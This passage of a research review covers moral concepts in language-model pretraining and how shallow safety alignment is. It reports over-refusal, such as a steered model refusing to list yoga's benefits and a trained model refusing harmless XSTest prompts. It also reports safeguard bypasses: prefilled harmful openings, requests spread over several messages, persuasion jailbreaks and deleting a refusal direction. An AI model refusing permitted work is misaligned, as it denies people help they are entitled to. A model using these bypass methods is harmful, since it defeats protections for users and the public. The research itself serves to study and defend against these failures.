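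Even a probe that passes all these tests might be detecting several unrelated things. A second paper, *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026), compared probes for six kinds of moral content on the same checkpoints. The categories come from Moral Foundations Theory, a scheme in moral psychology that divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and, in later versions, liberty. If the model had one general signal for moral content, the six probe directions would be nearly identical, with cosine similarities close to 1; six unrelated signals would give similarities close to 0.

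The average similarity between the six moral directions was 0.06 at step 0, 0.18 at step 1,000 and 0.34 at step 5,000, then fell gradually to 0.29 by step 36,000. In the finished model it was about 0.26, so the directions were mostly separate but had something in common. Six non-moral probes, for properties such as tense, number and topic, averaged only 0.013 when built in the same way. The moral directions may still share only emotional charge, because sentences about betrayal are more upsetting than sentences about greeting, and the paper has no matched control for emotion. Each probe was also trained on only 32 pairs, all of the loaded-word kind.

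Reblitz-Richardson also looked at dilemmas, such as a nurse who breaks hospital rules to ease a dying patient's pain. The two moral categories in conflict accounted for only about 12% of the direction that a probe learned for such a dilemma, compared with about 4% for two uninvolved categories. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the model represents moral tension itself. But there were only about 16 training pairs per dilemma, so some of the remaining 88% is probably noise.

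### Noise tolerance and the kind of training text

Once a probe reaches 95% accuracy, it has little room to register further change. Reblitz-Richardson therefore measured how much random noise a layer's activations could take before the probe failed. For layer $\ell$, the *critical noise* is

$$\sigma_\ell^* = \min\{\sigma : A_\ell(h_\ell+\varepsilon) < 0.6\}, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

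where $A_\ell$ is the probe's accuracy and $\varepsilon$ is noise of size $\sigma$. A low value means that a small disturbance is enough to blur the distinction, and Reblitz-Richardson calls such a representation fragile. Critical noise is high if the two groups are far apart in activation space or if the model stores the difference in many places.

For loaded words, the average fell from 18.3 at step 4,000 to 4.7 at step 36,000 while accuracy stayed level, but most of this drop was due to the scale of the activations, not to the moral distinction becoming more fragile. Activations in the late layers are about eight times as large as in the early ones, so the same noise disturbs an early layer much more, and activation sizes can also change during training. When Reblitz-Richardson scaled the noise to the typical size of each layer's activations, the average rose only slightly, from 13.8 to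 15.0.

The same measure gave a small hint that the kind of training text matters. Starting from the checkpoint at step 1,000, Reblitz-Richardson trained three copies of the model further:

- One read fables and fairy tales by Aesop, the Grimms and Andersen.
- One read short moral statements in repeated patterns, such as "Stealing is wrong".
- One read Darwin, as neutral text.

The probe's best accuracy afterwards was 74% for the copy trained on stories and 75% for the other two. After correction for scale, critical noise was 1.37 for the copy trained on moral statements, and 1.75 and 1.87 for the others. In a direct comparison, critical noise was 0.44 higher for the stories copy than for the statements copy, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.91. The correction removed about two-thirds of the gap found in the first analysis.

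Reblitz-Richardson suggests that the model memorised the statements as patterns of words, which left it with a moral distinction that small disturbances could upset. The model's prediction error on the statements fell steeply, from 5.5 to 1.0, while its error on the stories barely moved. But the repetition may explain the result better than the moral content does, because training on Darwin left the distinction about as robust as training on the fables did. A fourth copy trained on repetitive statements about something else, such as rocks, would have helped separate the two explanations. The experiment fits the data-dependent account in one respect, since the moral distinction was equally readable after training on different texts but not equally robust. The experiment did not test whether the three copies behaved differently.

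### Simple features before complex ones

These probes all look for properties that a researcher chose beforehand. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) avoided this in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* by using a *crosscoder*, a network that breaks the activations of many checkpoints into one shared list of features. Each input activates only a few features, and each feature has a separate strength at every checkpoint, so researchers can see when it appears and whether it lasts. Ge and colleagues applied the method to 32 checkpoints of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters.

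Around step 1,000, most features began to form, and the directions of most features changed so much that the old and new ones were almost unrelated. Before that, the models mainly learned simple token statistics, which Belrose and colleagues had also found to come first. These statistics alone explained most of the early fall in prediction error.

In the larger model, features that respond to the previous token appeared mostly between steps 1,000 and 5,000, while features that depend on wider context appeared mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. This matches the order in OLMo-2, where loaded words came before moral context, but the general tendency for simpler features to appear earlier is weak. When a language model rated 100 features for complexity, the correlation between its ratings and the time at which the features peaked was 0.31, so complexity accounted for only about a tenth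 of the variation in timing.

*Crosscoders* can also show changes that test scores miss, such as a model replacing specific cues with more abstract ones. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) compared pairs and triplets of checkpoints and found that some early features detected particular fragments of words, such as the "ans" in "vans", while later ones detected whole grammatical classes, such as nouns formed from verbs. This shift continued after accuracy had levelled off.

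Ge and colleagues also tested whether the features they found affected the model's answers. To continue "The teachers near the desk", a model has to match the verb to "teachers" rather than "desk". Features for plural nouns appeared first, and features that recognise the intervening phrase came later. Removing a few tens of the most important features disrupted the task at successive checkpoints. This is evidence that the model uses these grammatical features as well as containing them, but the study has no comparable test for moral content.

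### Moral structure before and after post-training

If moral concepts form in pretraining, base models should already contain them. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) compared seven base models with their post-trained versions. The models came from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families and had 7 to 70 billion parameters. The researchers used short scenarios to build a direction for each of five moral foundations, leaving out liberty. They then tested these directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation, which is a harder test than new scenarios in the same style.

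All five directions picked out the right posts better than chance in all seven base models, though some did so only slightly. The distance between posts with and without a label ranged from 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations, and at 0.16 the two groups overlap almost completely. The base models had some moral structure that carried over from tidy scenarios to ordinary writing, but this falls well short of reliably recognising which moral concern a post raises.

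Post-training changed the structure differently in each family. The separation for care grew by 0.35 standard deviations in Llama-3.1-8B, and the separation for sanctity grew by 0.25 in Mistral-7B. In Qwen2.5-7B, all five separations shrank, by between 0.09 and 0.34, while Llama-3.1-70B hardly changed. Yu and colleagues call this selective rewiring of a structure that pretraining had already produced. The comparison somewhat favours the base models, because it used each base model's best layer, which may not be the best layer after post-training.

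They also pushed activations along each direction while the models answered a moral questionnaire. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the answers moved steadily with the strength of the push. Post-training made the answers of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B more sensitive to the push and those of the Qwen models two to four times less sensitive. How strongly a moral direction affects a model's answers therefore depends on how the developer post-trained the model, even when the base model already had the direction. Part of the increase in Llama and Mistral may only mean that post-trained models are better at filling in questionnaires.

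These results favour the concept-first account of where moral structure comes from. They are less informative about alignment training, because answering a questionnaire about loyalty is a different task from deciding whether to refuse a request.

### When a concept becomes steerable

*Steering* means pushing a model's activations along a direction to change its output. Researchers have used it to study when in pretraining a representation can first affect behaviour, and their answers differ greatly.

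Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, studied the traits of evil, sycophancy, rudeness and humour in OLMo-3-7B. Base models do not follow instructions reliably, so the researchers described a character, Alex, and asked, for instance, what Alex would do with a neighbour's lost wallet. They kept only coherent text that showed the intended trait, then computed a direction for evil by subtracting the average activation for a harmless Alex from the average for an evil one. This direction could steer the model after 0.22% of pretraining. It may have formed earlier, since the method works only once the model can write coherent text.

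Steering towards evil reached its full effect after about 12 billion tokens. That is close to the 11 billion at which moral context passed 70% in OLMo-2 1B, though the models and measures are too different for the match to mean much. Steering towards humour had little effect even at the end of pretraining. Moskvoretskii and colleagues attribute the difference to how common and simple each trait is in online text.

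Even the earliest directions also steered the model after all of its post-training, although their cosine similarity with the directions from the end of pretraining was only about 0.3. Supervised fine-tuning weakened only steering towards rudeness, while preference optimisation weakened steering towards evil and sycophancy. This would make sense if example responses mainly taught a polite tone and preference data acted on the more serious traits, but four traits in one model are weak evidence for such a rule. Most of the results held on a second model, Apertus-8B, but early directions for evil had almost no effect on its post-trained version.

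Qian and colleagues had found something similar for truthfulness. They took a truthfulness direction from Amber halfway through pretraining and added it to the activations of the chat version. This raised a combined score for truthfulness and informativeness from 0.37 to 0.68, close to the 0.66 reached with a direction from the chat model itself. Performance on tests of general ability fell slightly in most cases.

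She, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?*, found a much later onset for emotions. In CrystalCoder, another open 7-billion-parameter model, steering the model towards anger had no clear effect until about 68% of the way through training, when the effect rose sharply. The model could write angry text on request well before that. Fear, like anger, became steerable earlier than sadness, surprise and disgust, which remained hard to steer.

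The gap between 0.22% and 68% probably has several causes. The models and methods differ, and anger is a different kind of property from an evil character. Moskvoretskii and colleagues set each push to a fixed fraction of the typical activation to make pushes comparable across checkpoints. She and colleagues used the same absolute push throughout, which can be too strong at one checkpoint and too weak at another. They also briefly fine-tuned each checkpoint on dialogue before testing it, so their results show what a checkpoint can do after some assistant training. A failed push at an early checkpoint may mean the model does not yet use the concept, or only that the researchers had a poor direction for it.

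The quality of the steering direction matters. She and colleagues found that emotions became steerable at about the time they became easier to separate in the activations. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) reports the same relationship across several families of finished models, where steering tends to work better when the positive and negative examples separate more clearly.

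### From availability to use

However, steering can fail even when a concept is separable. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) found that some concepts were present in a model but steering them had no effect, because their directions did not line up with the model's output. Across 24 families of concepts, a measure of this alignment predicted how strong the effect of steering would be, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models.

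The same finding also makes successful steering harder to interpret. If steering works to the extent that its direction points towards particular output words, then steering towards "evil" might work partly by making cruel wording more likely. That would be a change in form, and it would not show that the model uses a representation of harm to select its behaviour.

Reblitz-Richardson tried to find where the base model OLMo-3 7B uses moral content. At the end of pretraining, probes detected moral content best around layer 10 of 32, while interventions had the most effect at the first layer. Reblitz-Richardson presents this as exploratory because the best layer for probing varied from run to run and the interventions had no control for other kinds of content. A large effect at the first layer is also unsurprising, since an intervention there changes everything the later layers compute.

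Probes across pretraining can date when moral information becomes available, provided that the test sentences separate meaning from vocabulary. In the models studied so far, this happened early in pretraining, long before any refusal training. If an assistant built on such a model refuses a harmless question because of an alarming word, the cause is unlikely to be a complete lack of moral concepts in the base model. But a probe on the base model cannot show whether the refusal depends on the word alone or on an imprecise concept.

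## Base and aligned models compared word by word

Researchers can give a base model and its aligned version the same request and partial response, then compare what each predicts next. The differences show what post-training changed in the output. In early comparisons, these differences were few, mostly stylistic and largest at the start of the response. This is weaker support for the form-first account than it seems, because a few different words can change what a response does, and those words can depend on a concept as easily as on a cue.

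### A thousand examples

The superficial alignment hypothesis, proposed in *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023), is that alignment mainly teaches a model a format for knowledge it already has. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on only 1,000 examples, with varied prompts and a uniform style of response. On 300 test prompts, human judges rated its responses equal to or better than those of GPT-4, the leading model of the time, in 43% of cases. Zhou and colleagues took this as evidence for the hypothesis.

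Only 13 of the training examples involved harmful requests. The model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent. It failed more often when the intent was implicit. The form-first account predicts this, since prompts with implicit intent contain fewer alarming words, but ten prompts are too few to establish it.

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) had Llama-2-7B-Chat answer 1,000 queries. At each position, they gave the base model the same query and the response so far, and checked how highly it ranked the token the chat model chose. The base model ranked that token first at 77.7% of positions and in its top three at 92.2%. The remaining tokens were mostly stylistic, such as "Thank", "However" and "Remember", but also included refusal words such as "cannot" and "sorry".

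These percentages may overstate how superficial alignment is. Once a response has begun "I cannot help with", most models will continue it similarly, so agreement at later positions does not mean that the base model would have refused on its own. The count also gives every token equal weight, although a single "cannot" may determine whether the user receives dangerous instructions.

Changing a few tokens can greatly affect a model's accuracy in mathematics. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba, compares the base model Qwen2.5-32B with versions improved by reinforcement learning. In one of these versions, next-token predictions were almost unchanged at more than 98% of positions. The team had the base model write solutions to competition problems, but took the next token from the trained version at some of the positions where their predictions differed strongly.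 Substituting about 38 tokens per solution, under 4% of the total, raised accuracy from 8% to 25%, which matched the trained version. Substituting about 29 of the base model's tokens into each of the trained version's solutions lowered its accuracy to 8%.

Most of the tokens that made this difference were also already likely under the base model. A base model may therefore have nearly everything it needs to produce a better answer but rarely produce one.

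### The hypothesis as a claim about program length

*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024), one of the critical replies, found that a handful of examples gave models the right style, but that scores in mathematics and multi-step question answering kept rising as examples were added. It called the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification". *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) also argues that reasoning ability may be less superficial than politeness or safety disclaimers.

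Vergara-Browne and colleagues respond by including the level of performance in the hypothesis. Their measure, the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score, can be small for a good score and very large for the best possible one. Nobody can compute the shortest length exactly, so they built many programs and recorded each one's length and score. Some programs contained a compressed prompt, and others contained compressed training examples or a small set of extra weights. The length includes these contents, but not the model itself or standard software libraries.

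On school mathematics problems, three base models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without help. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, brought the largest, OLMo-3 32B, to 72.2%. A program of 151 kilobytes brought it to 78.4%, and much longer programs hardly improved on that. For translation from English to French, a program of 3,992 bits raised the smaller OLMo-3 7B from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with human translations.

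Reaching a base model's best score could take a much longer program. The base version of SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, kept improving at mathematics until the program reached about 6.2 gigabytes, roughly the size of the model itself. After post-training, lengthening the program beyond about 10,000 bits made little difference. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that pretraining makes strong performance possible and post-training lets a short program reach it. Familiarity may explain part of the difference, because the post-training data included training examples for the same mathematics and instruction-following tests.

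All of these lengths are upper limits, since a shorter program may exist. They measure how much information an adaptation adds, not how much the adapted model can do with it. For example, a prompt of a few hundred bytes can show a model how to set out a calculation, but the model must already be able to do the arithmetic.

### The opening of a refusal

For harmful requests, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, measured where in a response the aligned and base models differ. They took 330 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer, and ran these texts through Llama-2-7B, Gemma-7B and the chat versions of both. At output position $k$, the average divergence is

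$$\overline{D}(k)=\frac{1}{|S_k|}\sum_{(x,y)\in S_k} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\,\big\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\big)$$

Here $x$ is the request, $y_{<k}$ is the answer up to that position, $S_k$ is the set of examples long enough to have a $k$-th token, and $\pi$ is a model's probability distribution over the next token. The Kullback–Leibler divergence compares two such distributions, $P$ and $Q$, across every possible token $v$:

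$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_v P(v)\log_2\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

It is zero when the distributions are identical, and it grows when the aligned model favours tokens that the base model considers unlikely.

An invented example shows a concentrated difference. Suppose only two tokens are possible at each position, one that leads into a refusal and one that leads into an answer. At the first position, the aligned model gives the refusal token a probability of 96% and the base model gives it 10%, so the divergence is about 3 bits. Ten tokens into a harmful answer, the aligned model gives the refusal token 3% and the base model gives it 2%. The divergence is about 0.003 bits, and the aligned model is almost as likely as the base model to continue the answer.

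Qi and colleagues found that the divergence in both pairs of models was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Consistent with this, the chat models refused nearly all the harmful requests when they wrote the whole response, but more than half of their responses were harmful when they continued from a short harmful opening.

The base models could also continue a refusal, though they seldom began one. The Llama base model gave harmful responses to 69% of the requests and the Gemma base model to 85%, but when Qi and colleagues started the response with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rates fell to 2% and 1%. Alignment training could therefore reduce harmful responses just by teaching the model to open with a stock refusal, which the model could already continue from pretraining. The Llama chat model opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96% of cases.

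This is good evidence that the form of a refusal depends heavily on its opening. It doesn't show whether the opening depends on a cue or a concept, because the divergence could be the same either way.

### Why training changes the opening most

Qi and colleagues attribute the pattern to gaps in the training data. People who write example responses do not normally start helping with a crime and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, a model that already opens with refusals almost never produces a harmful opening, so it is almost never corrected for what it would write after one.

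*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* adds an explanation based on gradients. During SFT, if the model assigns probability $p$ to the correct next token, the gradient on that token's score has size $1-p$. This size is 0.95 for a token with a probability of 5% and 0.01 for one with a probability of 99%. Since a base model can predict the rest of a refusal once it has seen the opening, most of the gradient should come from the first few tokens. The paper proves that if the base model predicts all later tokens with probability above $1-\epsilon$, the gradient from its predictions at those positions is at most a constant times $\sqrt{2\epsilon}$ when training starts. It extends the argument to direct preference optimisation.

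The measurements only partly support the proof's assumption. In Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the average probability of the next token rose sharply after the opening but levelled off at around 0.5, far from certainty. At that level, a token still produces about half the maximum training signal. The argument explains why training changes the opening more, but not why it would barely change later positions.

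*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) gives another reason. All later predictions depend on the early tokens, so the weights that process those tokens receive corrections from many parts of the loss, while the signal from later tokens is weaker. This would apply to any training on token sequences, but how concentrated the changes are varies with the method. In *Sparse but Critical*, SFT on mathematics changed predictions throughout the response, with an extra peak at the start, whereas reinforcement learning left most predictions unchanged. The training data and method must therefore explain part of the pattern.

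### Training models to recover

If models lack examples of refusing after a bad start, developers can supply them. Qi and colleagues wrote 256 training examples, each with a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. They mixed these with ordinary instructions and trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on the mixture. They trained the model to refuse immediately half the time, and after between 1 and 100 tokens of the harmful answer the rest of the time.

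When the response began with five tokens of a harmful answer, the rate of harmful completions fell from 42% to 3%. With 40 tokens, it fell from 57% to 4.5%. The model also diverged more from the base model at later positions. Its win rate on a test of general helpfulness fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%.

They also tested how much the opening matters by protecting it. Fine-tuning the same chat model on harmless summaries of conversations raised its rate of harmful responses from 1.5% to 23%. When they strongly penalised changes to the first five output tokens, the rate rose only to 3%, and the summaries were almost as good. Much of this model's safety evidently depended on those few tokens.

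Models released a year later showed the same weakness. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) tested several model families, including OpenAI's open model gpt-oss and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. All the models refused plainly harmful requests almost every time, but far less often when their response already contained part of a harmful answer. Claude Sonnet 4 kept refusing after longer stretches of harmful text than most. A version of Gemma 2 with recovery training refused much more often than the ordinary version, but still only about half the time after 500 tokens of harmful text. Zhang and colleagues conclude that recovery training makes models fail later in the response but does not prevent the failure. They measured refusals, not divergence, so their results show that the weakness persisted, but not that these models' training had changed only the opening.

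Training a model to reason about safety before it replies can produce a different pattern. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which rewards sound safety reasoning, reports that the trained model diverges strongly from the base model throughout its responses to harmful requests, but only slightly on general tasks. Strong divergence shows only that the model changed, though, and new stock phrases throughout a response would also cause it.

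*SHALLOWDEFEND* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) offers a more closely tested counterexample. Its models write a short assessment of the user's intent, then a decision to comply or refuse, then a reply. Reinforcement learning rewarded them for making the right decision in conversations already known to be harmful or harmless. This training changed next-token predictions across the positions where the assessment would normally appear, not just in the first few tokens. The effect peaked near the decision and then faded.

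That comparison has two problems. The starting models had already been through safety training, so it shows only the effect of the additional training. Ma and colleagues also measured divergence along the starting model's ordinary reply. That reply contained no assessment or decision, so they could match positions only by counting tokens.

Replacing the models' written decisions provided stronger evidence. When the decision was changed to "refuse", even the models without the additional training replied safely every time. When it was changed to "comply", those models often gave harmful replies, while the trained ones remained much safer. The training had therefore changed the reply as well as the decision. But the trained models became less safe as more harmful text appeared in the reply, especially the one based on Qwen3-8B. One Llama version also refused 20% of the harmless questions in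 XSTest, compared with 10% for the starting model, which suggests that its assessments still relied partly on alarming wording.

### How much of alignment is restyling?

The positions that changed do not show how much of the model had to change. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, estimated this by changing only the last step of the base model's computation. In that step, a matrix $W_b$ turns the final activation $f_b(x)$ into a score for every possible next token. They kept the rest of the model fixed and learned an adjustment $\Delta W$, so that the scores became

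$$(W_b+\Delta W)\,f_b(x)$$

Chen and colleagues trained the adjustment to match the aligned model's next-token probabilities. It could change which tokens the base model preferred in a given internal state, but not how the model combined information from different parts of the text. They call whatever this adjustment can reproduce *superficial knowledge*.

The table shows their results for two sizes of Llama 2. For harmful responses, lower is better.

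| Model | Harmful responses (AdvBench) | Mathematics correct | Truthful and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B base | 66% | 3.7% | 34% |
| 7B base with new output layer | 0% | 14.0% | 66% |
| 7B chat | 0% | 23.0% | 68% |
| 13B base | 80% | 6.6% | 23% |
| 13B base with new output layer | 0% | 22.6% | 55% |
| 13B chat | 0% | 32.4% | 71% |

The new output layer reproduced the whole safety gain and the whole gain on a test of toxic language. On average, it reproduced 58% of the gain in mathematics and 78% of the gain in truthfulness. It also removed nearly all the divergence over roughly the first ten tokens of a response, but less of it after that.

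In one example, the new output layer gave the base model the form of a worked solution without making its arithmetic reliable. A customer spends $204, $160 and $330 on pastries, for a total of $694. The base model alone added the three prices per dozen and ignored the quantities. With the new output layer, it set out the problem step by step, as the chat model did, and calculated each subtotal correctly, but gave the total as $894.

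The safety result is harder to interpret because AdvBench contains only harmful requests and so cannot measure over-refusal, as Kim and Kim's two models showed. Chen and colleagues' results therefore show that restyling is enough to pass this safety test, but not that it enables a model to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

A restyled model that could tell harmful requests from similarly worded harmless ones would be evidence for the concept-first account. The new output layer receives only the base model's final activation. If the restyled model refused to help blow up a house but answered a question about blowing up a balloon, the base model must already have represented the two requests differently.

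Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no reason to call knowledge superficial only if a change to the last layer can bring it out. When they adapted OLMo-3 7B to mathematics, other methods reached higher scores with shorter programs than retraining the output layer did. The missing 42% of the mathematics gain may therefore include abilities that the base model had but that changing the last layer could not bring out.

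### Three meanings of "shallow"

Alignment can be shallow in at least three senses:

- It may change few output positions, as in Qi and colleagues' measurements.
- It may change few internal components, such as Chen and colleagues' output layer or a single direction that controls refusal.
- It may work in few kinds of situation, such as direct requests in chat.

Ma and colleagues' results illustrate the last of these. The researchers instructed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to assess each request and decide, but did not train it further. It produced a harmful reply to at most 9% of direct harmful requests, even with twelve attempts at each. When a harmful request was spread over several messages, 37% of the model's final replies were harmful.

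A change that is shallow in one sense may not be shallow in another. Training may alter weights throughout a model just to change the first token of a response, because every layer helps produce that token. Chen and colleagues changed a single component, but it acts at every position, and in the pastry problem it altered the wording from the first line to the last.

The number of token positions where the two models differ is also a poor guide to the range of situations the aligned behaviour covers. A model could choose between refusing and complying entirely at the first token and still choose correctly in any language or setting. Recovery training changes predictions deep into a response, but if all its examples are single requests in chat, the model may still fail in longer conversations or when it operates software tools. The size of the internal change is a poor guide too, since a model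 may change a lot by memorising particular requests, or change little by connecting refusal to something it recognises in many settings.

Chat models mark the start of each assistant turn with special tokens. When Zhang and colleagues inserted these tokens partway through a harmful answer, well-aligned models usually stopped and refused. Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate returned to over 95%, even after 500 tokens of harmful text. Inserting the tokens did not change any weights, so the models must already have had what they needed to refuse at that point, even though they did not use it when the answer continued without the tokens.

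They also trained linear probes on the activations at the inserted tokens. These probes separated harmful from harmless conversations with over 99.5% accuracy in every model family they tested and continued to detect harmful answers up to 2,500 tokens long. Probes on the most recent word of the answer did much worse. In a DeepSeek model that often failed to refuse even after the insertion, the probe still identified nearly all the harmful answers.

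The probes may have partly detected vocabulary, since a long harmful answer contains many telltale words. Even so, they show that information about harm can remain available when the model's behaviour no longer depends on it. Alignment could therefore be shallow in output positions even if the concept-first account is correct.

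## Recognising harm and refusing as separate steps inside the model

Zhang and colleagues' probes detected harm in answers that models kept writing. This suggests that a model recognises harm in one step and refuses in another, and that the connection between the steps can fail. To test this, researchers have looked for a direction in the model's activations for each step and tried to change one without the other. Most of their results support the separation, but they differ on how closely the two directions align. Some base models also refuse harmful requests, so it is unclear how much of the connection has to come from alignment training.

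### Finding a refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran 13 open chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. For each model, they subtracted the average activation on the harmless instructions from the average on the harmful ones, at every layer and at several token positions. Each subtraction gave a candidate direction, and they kept the one that controlled refusals best while changing other behaviour least. When they deleted this direction, the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests. When they added it, the models refused harmless ones, and one Gemma model declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

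In the yoga example, the push may have led the model to represent yoga as dangerous, or it may only have led the model to open with a refusal and then supply a reason that fitted. The subtraction cannot separate these explanations, because the two sets of instructions differed both in whether they were harmful and in whether the models were about to refuse them. Arditi and colleagues also chose the direction for its effect on refusals, which they counted by searching for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry". "Refusal direction" is a fair name for what it does, but the experiment leaves open whether the direction represents harm.

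### Eleven directions with much the same effect

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) repeated the subtraction with 11 sets of requests that models decline, rightly or wrongly. Some asked for help with crimes or hateful text. Others were harmless but left out necessary information, asked for something the model could not do, or treated it as a person with a body. In Gemma-2-9B, pairs of the resulting directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and several were close to perpendicular.

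Pushing along any of these directions had much the same effect. As the push grew stronger, Gemma and two other chat models refused more requests, both harmful and harmless, until in most cases they refused nearly everything. The directions differed mainly in the style of refusal they produced. The one from requests that treated the model as a person led it to stress that it was not human, and the one from incomplete requests led to short statements of confusion. Part of the similarity is a ceiling effect, since two pushes that both produce refusals almost every time can't differ much in their refusal rates.

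In Gemma, deleting any one of the 11 directions removed at most 14% of the refusals in a mixed test set, while deleting a direction built from examples of all 11 kinds of refusal removed 81%. Deleting the mixed direction removed 87% in Qwen-7B and 70% in Llama-3-8B, although in Qwen some single directions also removed more than half. Joad and colleagues then used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into features as a crosscoder does, but for a single model. They found a small core of features shared by many kinds of refusal and a longer list tied to particular styles and topics.

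These results make it less likely that the shared part of refusal represents harm. Requests with missing information are not harmful, yet the direction derived from them could also make a model refuse. The shared part seems closer to the form of a refusal. If so, any representation of harm that influences refusals must be separate from it, probably earlier in the model's processing.

### A task in which "Certainly" means harmful

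In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared activations at two token positions in chat models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 families. The first was the last token of the user's instruction, and the second was the last token of the prompt, after the formatting tokens that follow the instruction.

Researchers sorted requests by whether they were harmful and whether the model refused them. Activations for harmful requests that the model refused formed one reference cluster, and those for harmless requests that it accepted formed another. At the end of the instruction, activations for harmful requests that the model accepted were closer to the harmful cluster, and those for harmless requests that it refused were closer to the harmless one. At the end of the prompt, this pattern reversed, so the activations there grouped by whether the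 model was about to refuse or accept.

The harmless requests that the model refused fell nearer the harmless cluster, which suggests that the activations at the end of the instruction track more than alarming words. Models mostly refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, so if the activations had tracked only alarming words, these requests should have fallen nearer the harmful cluster. In such cases, over-refusal seems to arise after the model has represented the request as harmless.

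Zhao and colleagues acknowledge another explanation for the clusters at the end of the prompt, which is that the activations there might still track harm while the model misjudges some of the requests. To rule this out, they took a harmfulness direction from the end of the instruction and a refusal direction from the end of the prompt, then tested both on a *reply inversion* task. The prompt describes what a user wants and asks whether it could cause harm. The model must answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise, so a harmful request calls for agreement and a harmless one calls for a word that resembles a refusal. The table gives two examples from their presentation of the work.

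| What the user wants | No push | Push along the harmfulness direction | Push towards refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| To make a cake | "No" | "Certainly" (pushed towards harmful) | "No" |
| To make a bomb | "Certainly" | "No" (pushed towards harmless) | "No" |

The harmfulness direction provides the stronger evidence. Shifting the model's representation of a harmless request along this direction makes the model refuse in an ordinary conversation but say "Certainly" in the inversion task. A change in the model's assessment of the request could explain both responses, which would not be possible if the direction only promoted refusal words.

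The bomb example is more informative about the refusal direction than the cake example. Pushing the model along this direction changed its correct answer about the bomb from "Certainly" to "No", as if the push promoted negative words whatever they meant in context. If so, the "No" about the cake is weak evidence that the model's assessment of the cake stayed the same, because the push could have hidden a change towards "harmful". In an online discussion of the work, Zhao and colleagues agreed that the direction may elicit refusal words directly, and said it was worth studying whether models have any representation of the idea of declining to answer.

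The researchers also found that harmfulness directions varied more than refusal directions between kinds of risk, such as different categories of crime or abuse. Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests changed its representation of harmfulness very little, so the training had mostly affected the connection between that representation and behaviour. The researchers began with models that already had both the concept and the connection, so the results don't show that models acquire the concept first.

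A classifier built on the harmfulness representation provides some further evidence that the representation tracks more than wording. On harmful requests that used persuasion to get past Qwen2's refusals, the classifier was 75% accurate, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a model trained specifically to detect unsafe content. But persuasive requests may still contain telltale words, so this result doesn't rule out that the classifier relies on wording.

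*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yeo, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) also finds the two steps in order. It separates features specific to particular kinds of harm from features that all the refusals shared. Suppressing the harm features reduced the activity of the refusal features, with a suppression rate of 48% in Gemma-2-2B and 51% in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 5% and 19% for random features. It also reduced the probability of opening with "I", as in "I cannot", much more than suppressing random features did. Harm features therefore seem to drive refusal features in these models, as the concept-first account would predict. *HARC* (2026) also reports separable directions and proposes fine-tuning that couples them more tightly.

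### Harm without refusal in other settings

A model that refuses a request in English may comply with it in another language. Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Refusal Direction Is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* that refusal directions from one language worked in others, so this difference in behaviour needs another explanation. In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) looked for an explanation in Sarvam-30B, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They used 100 harmful requests, each paired with a matching harmless request, in English and five Indian languages.

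The harm directions were nearly the same across languages, with cosine similarities of about 0.95 between Indian languages and 0.90 between Indian languages and English. Kompella and Mahajan then built a refusal direction by comparing the model's activations at its verdict in cases it refused and cases it answered. This direction was almost perpendicular to the harm direction, with a cosine similarity of no more than 0.10 at any layer.

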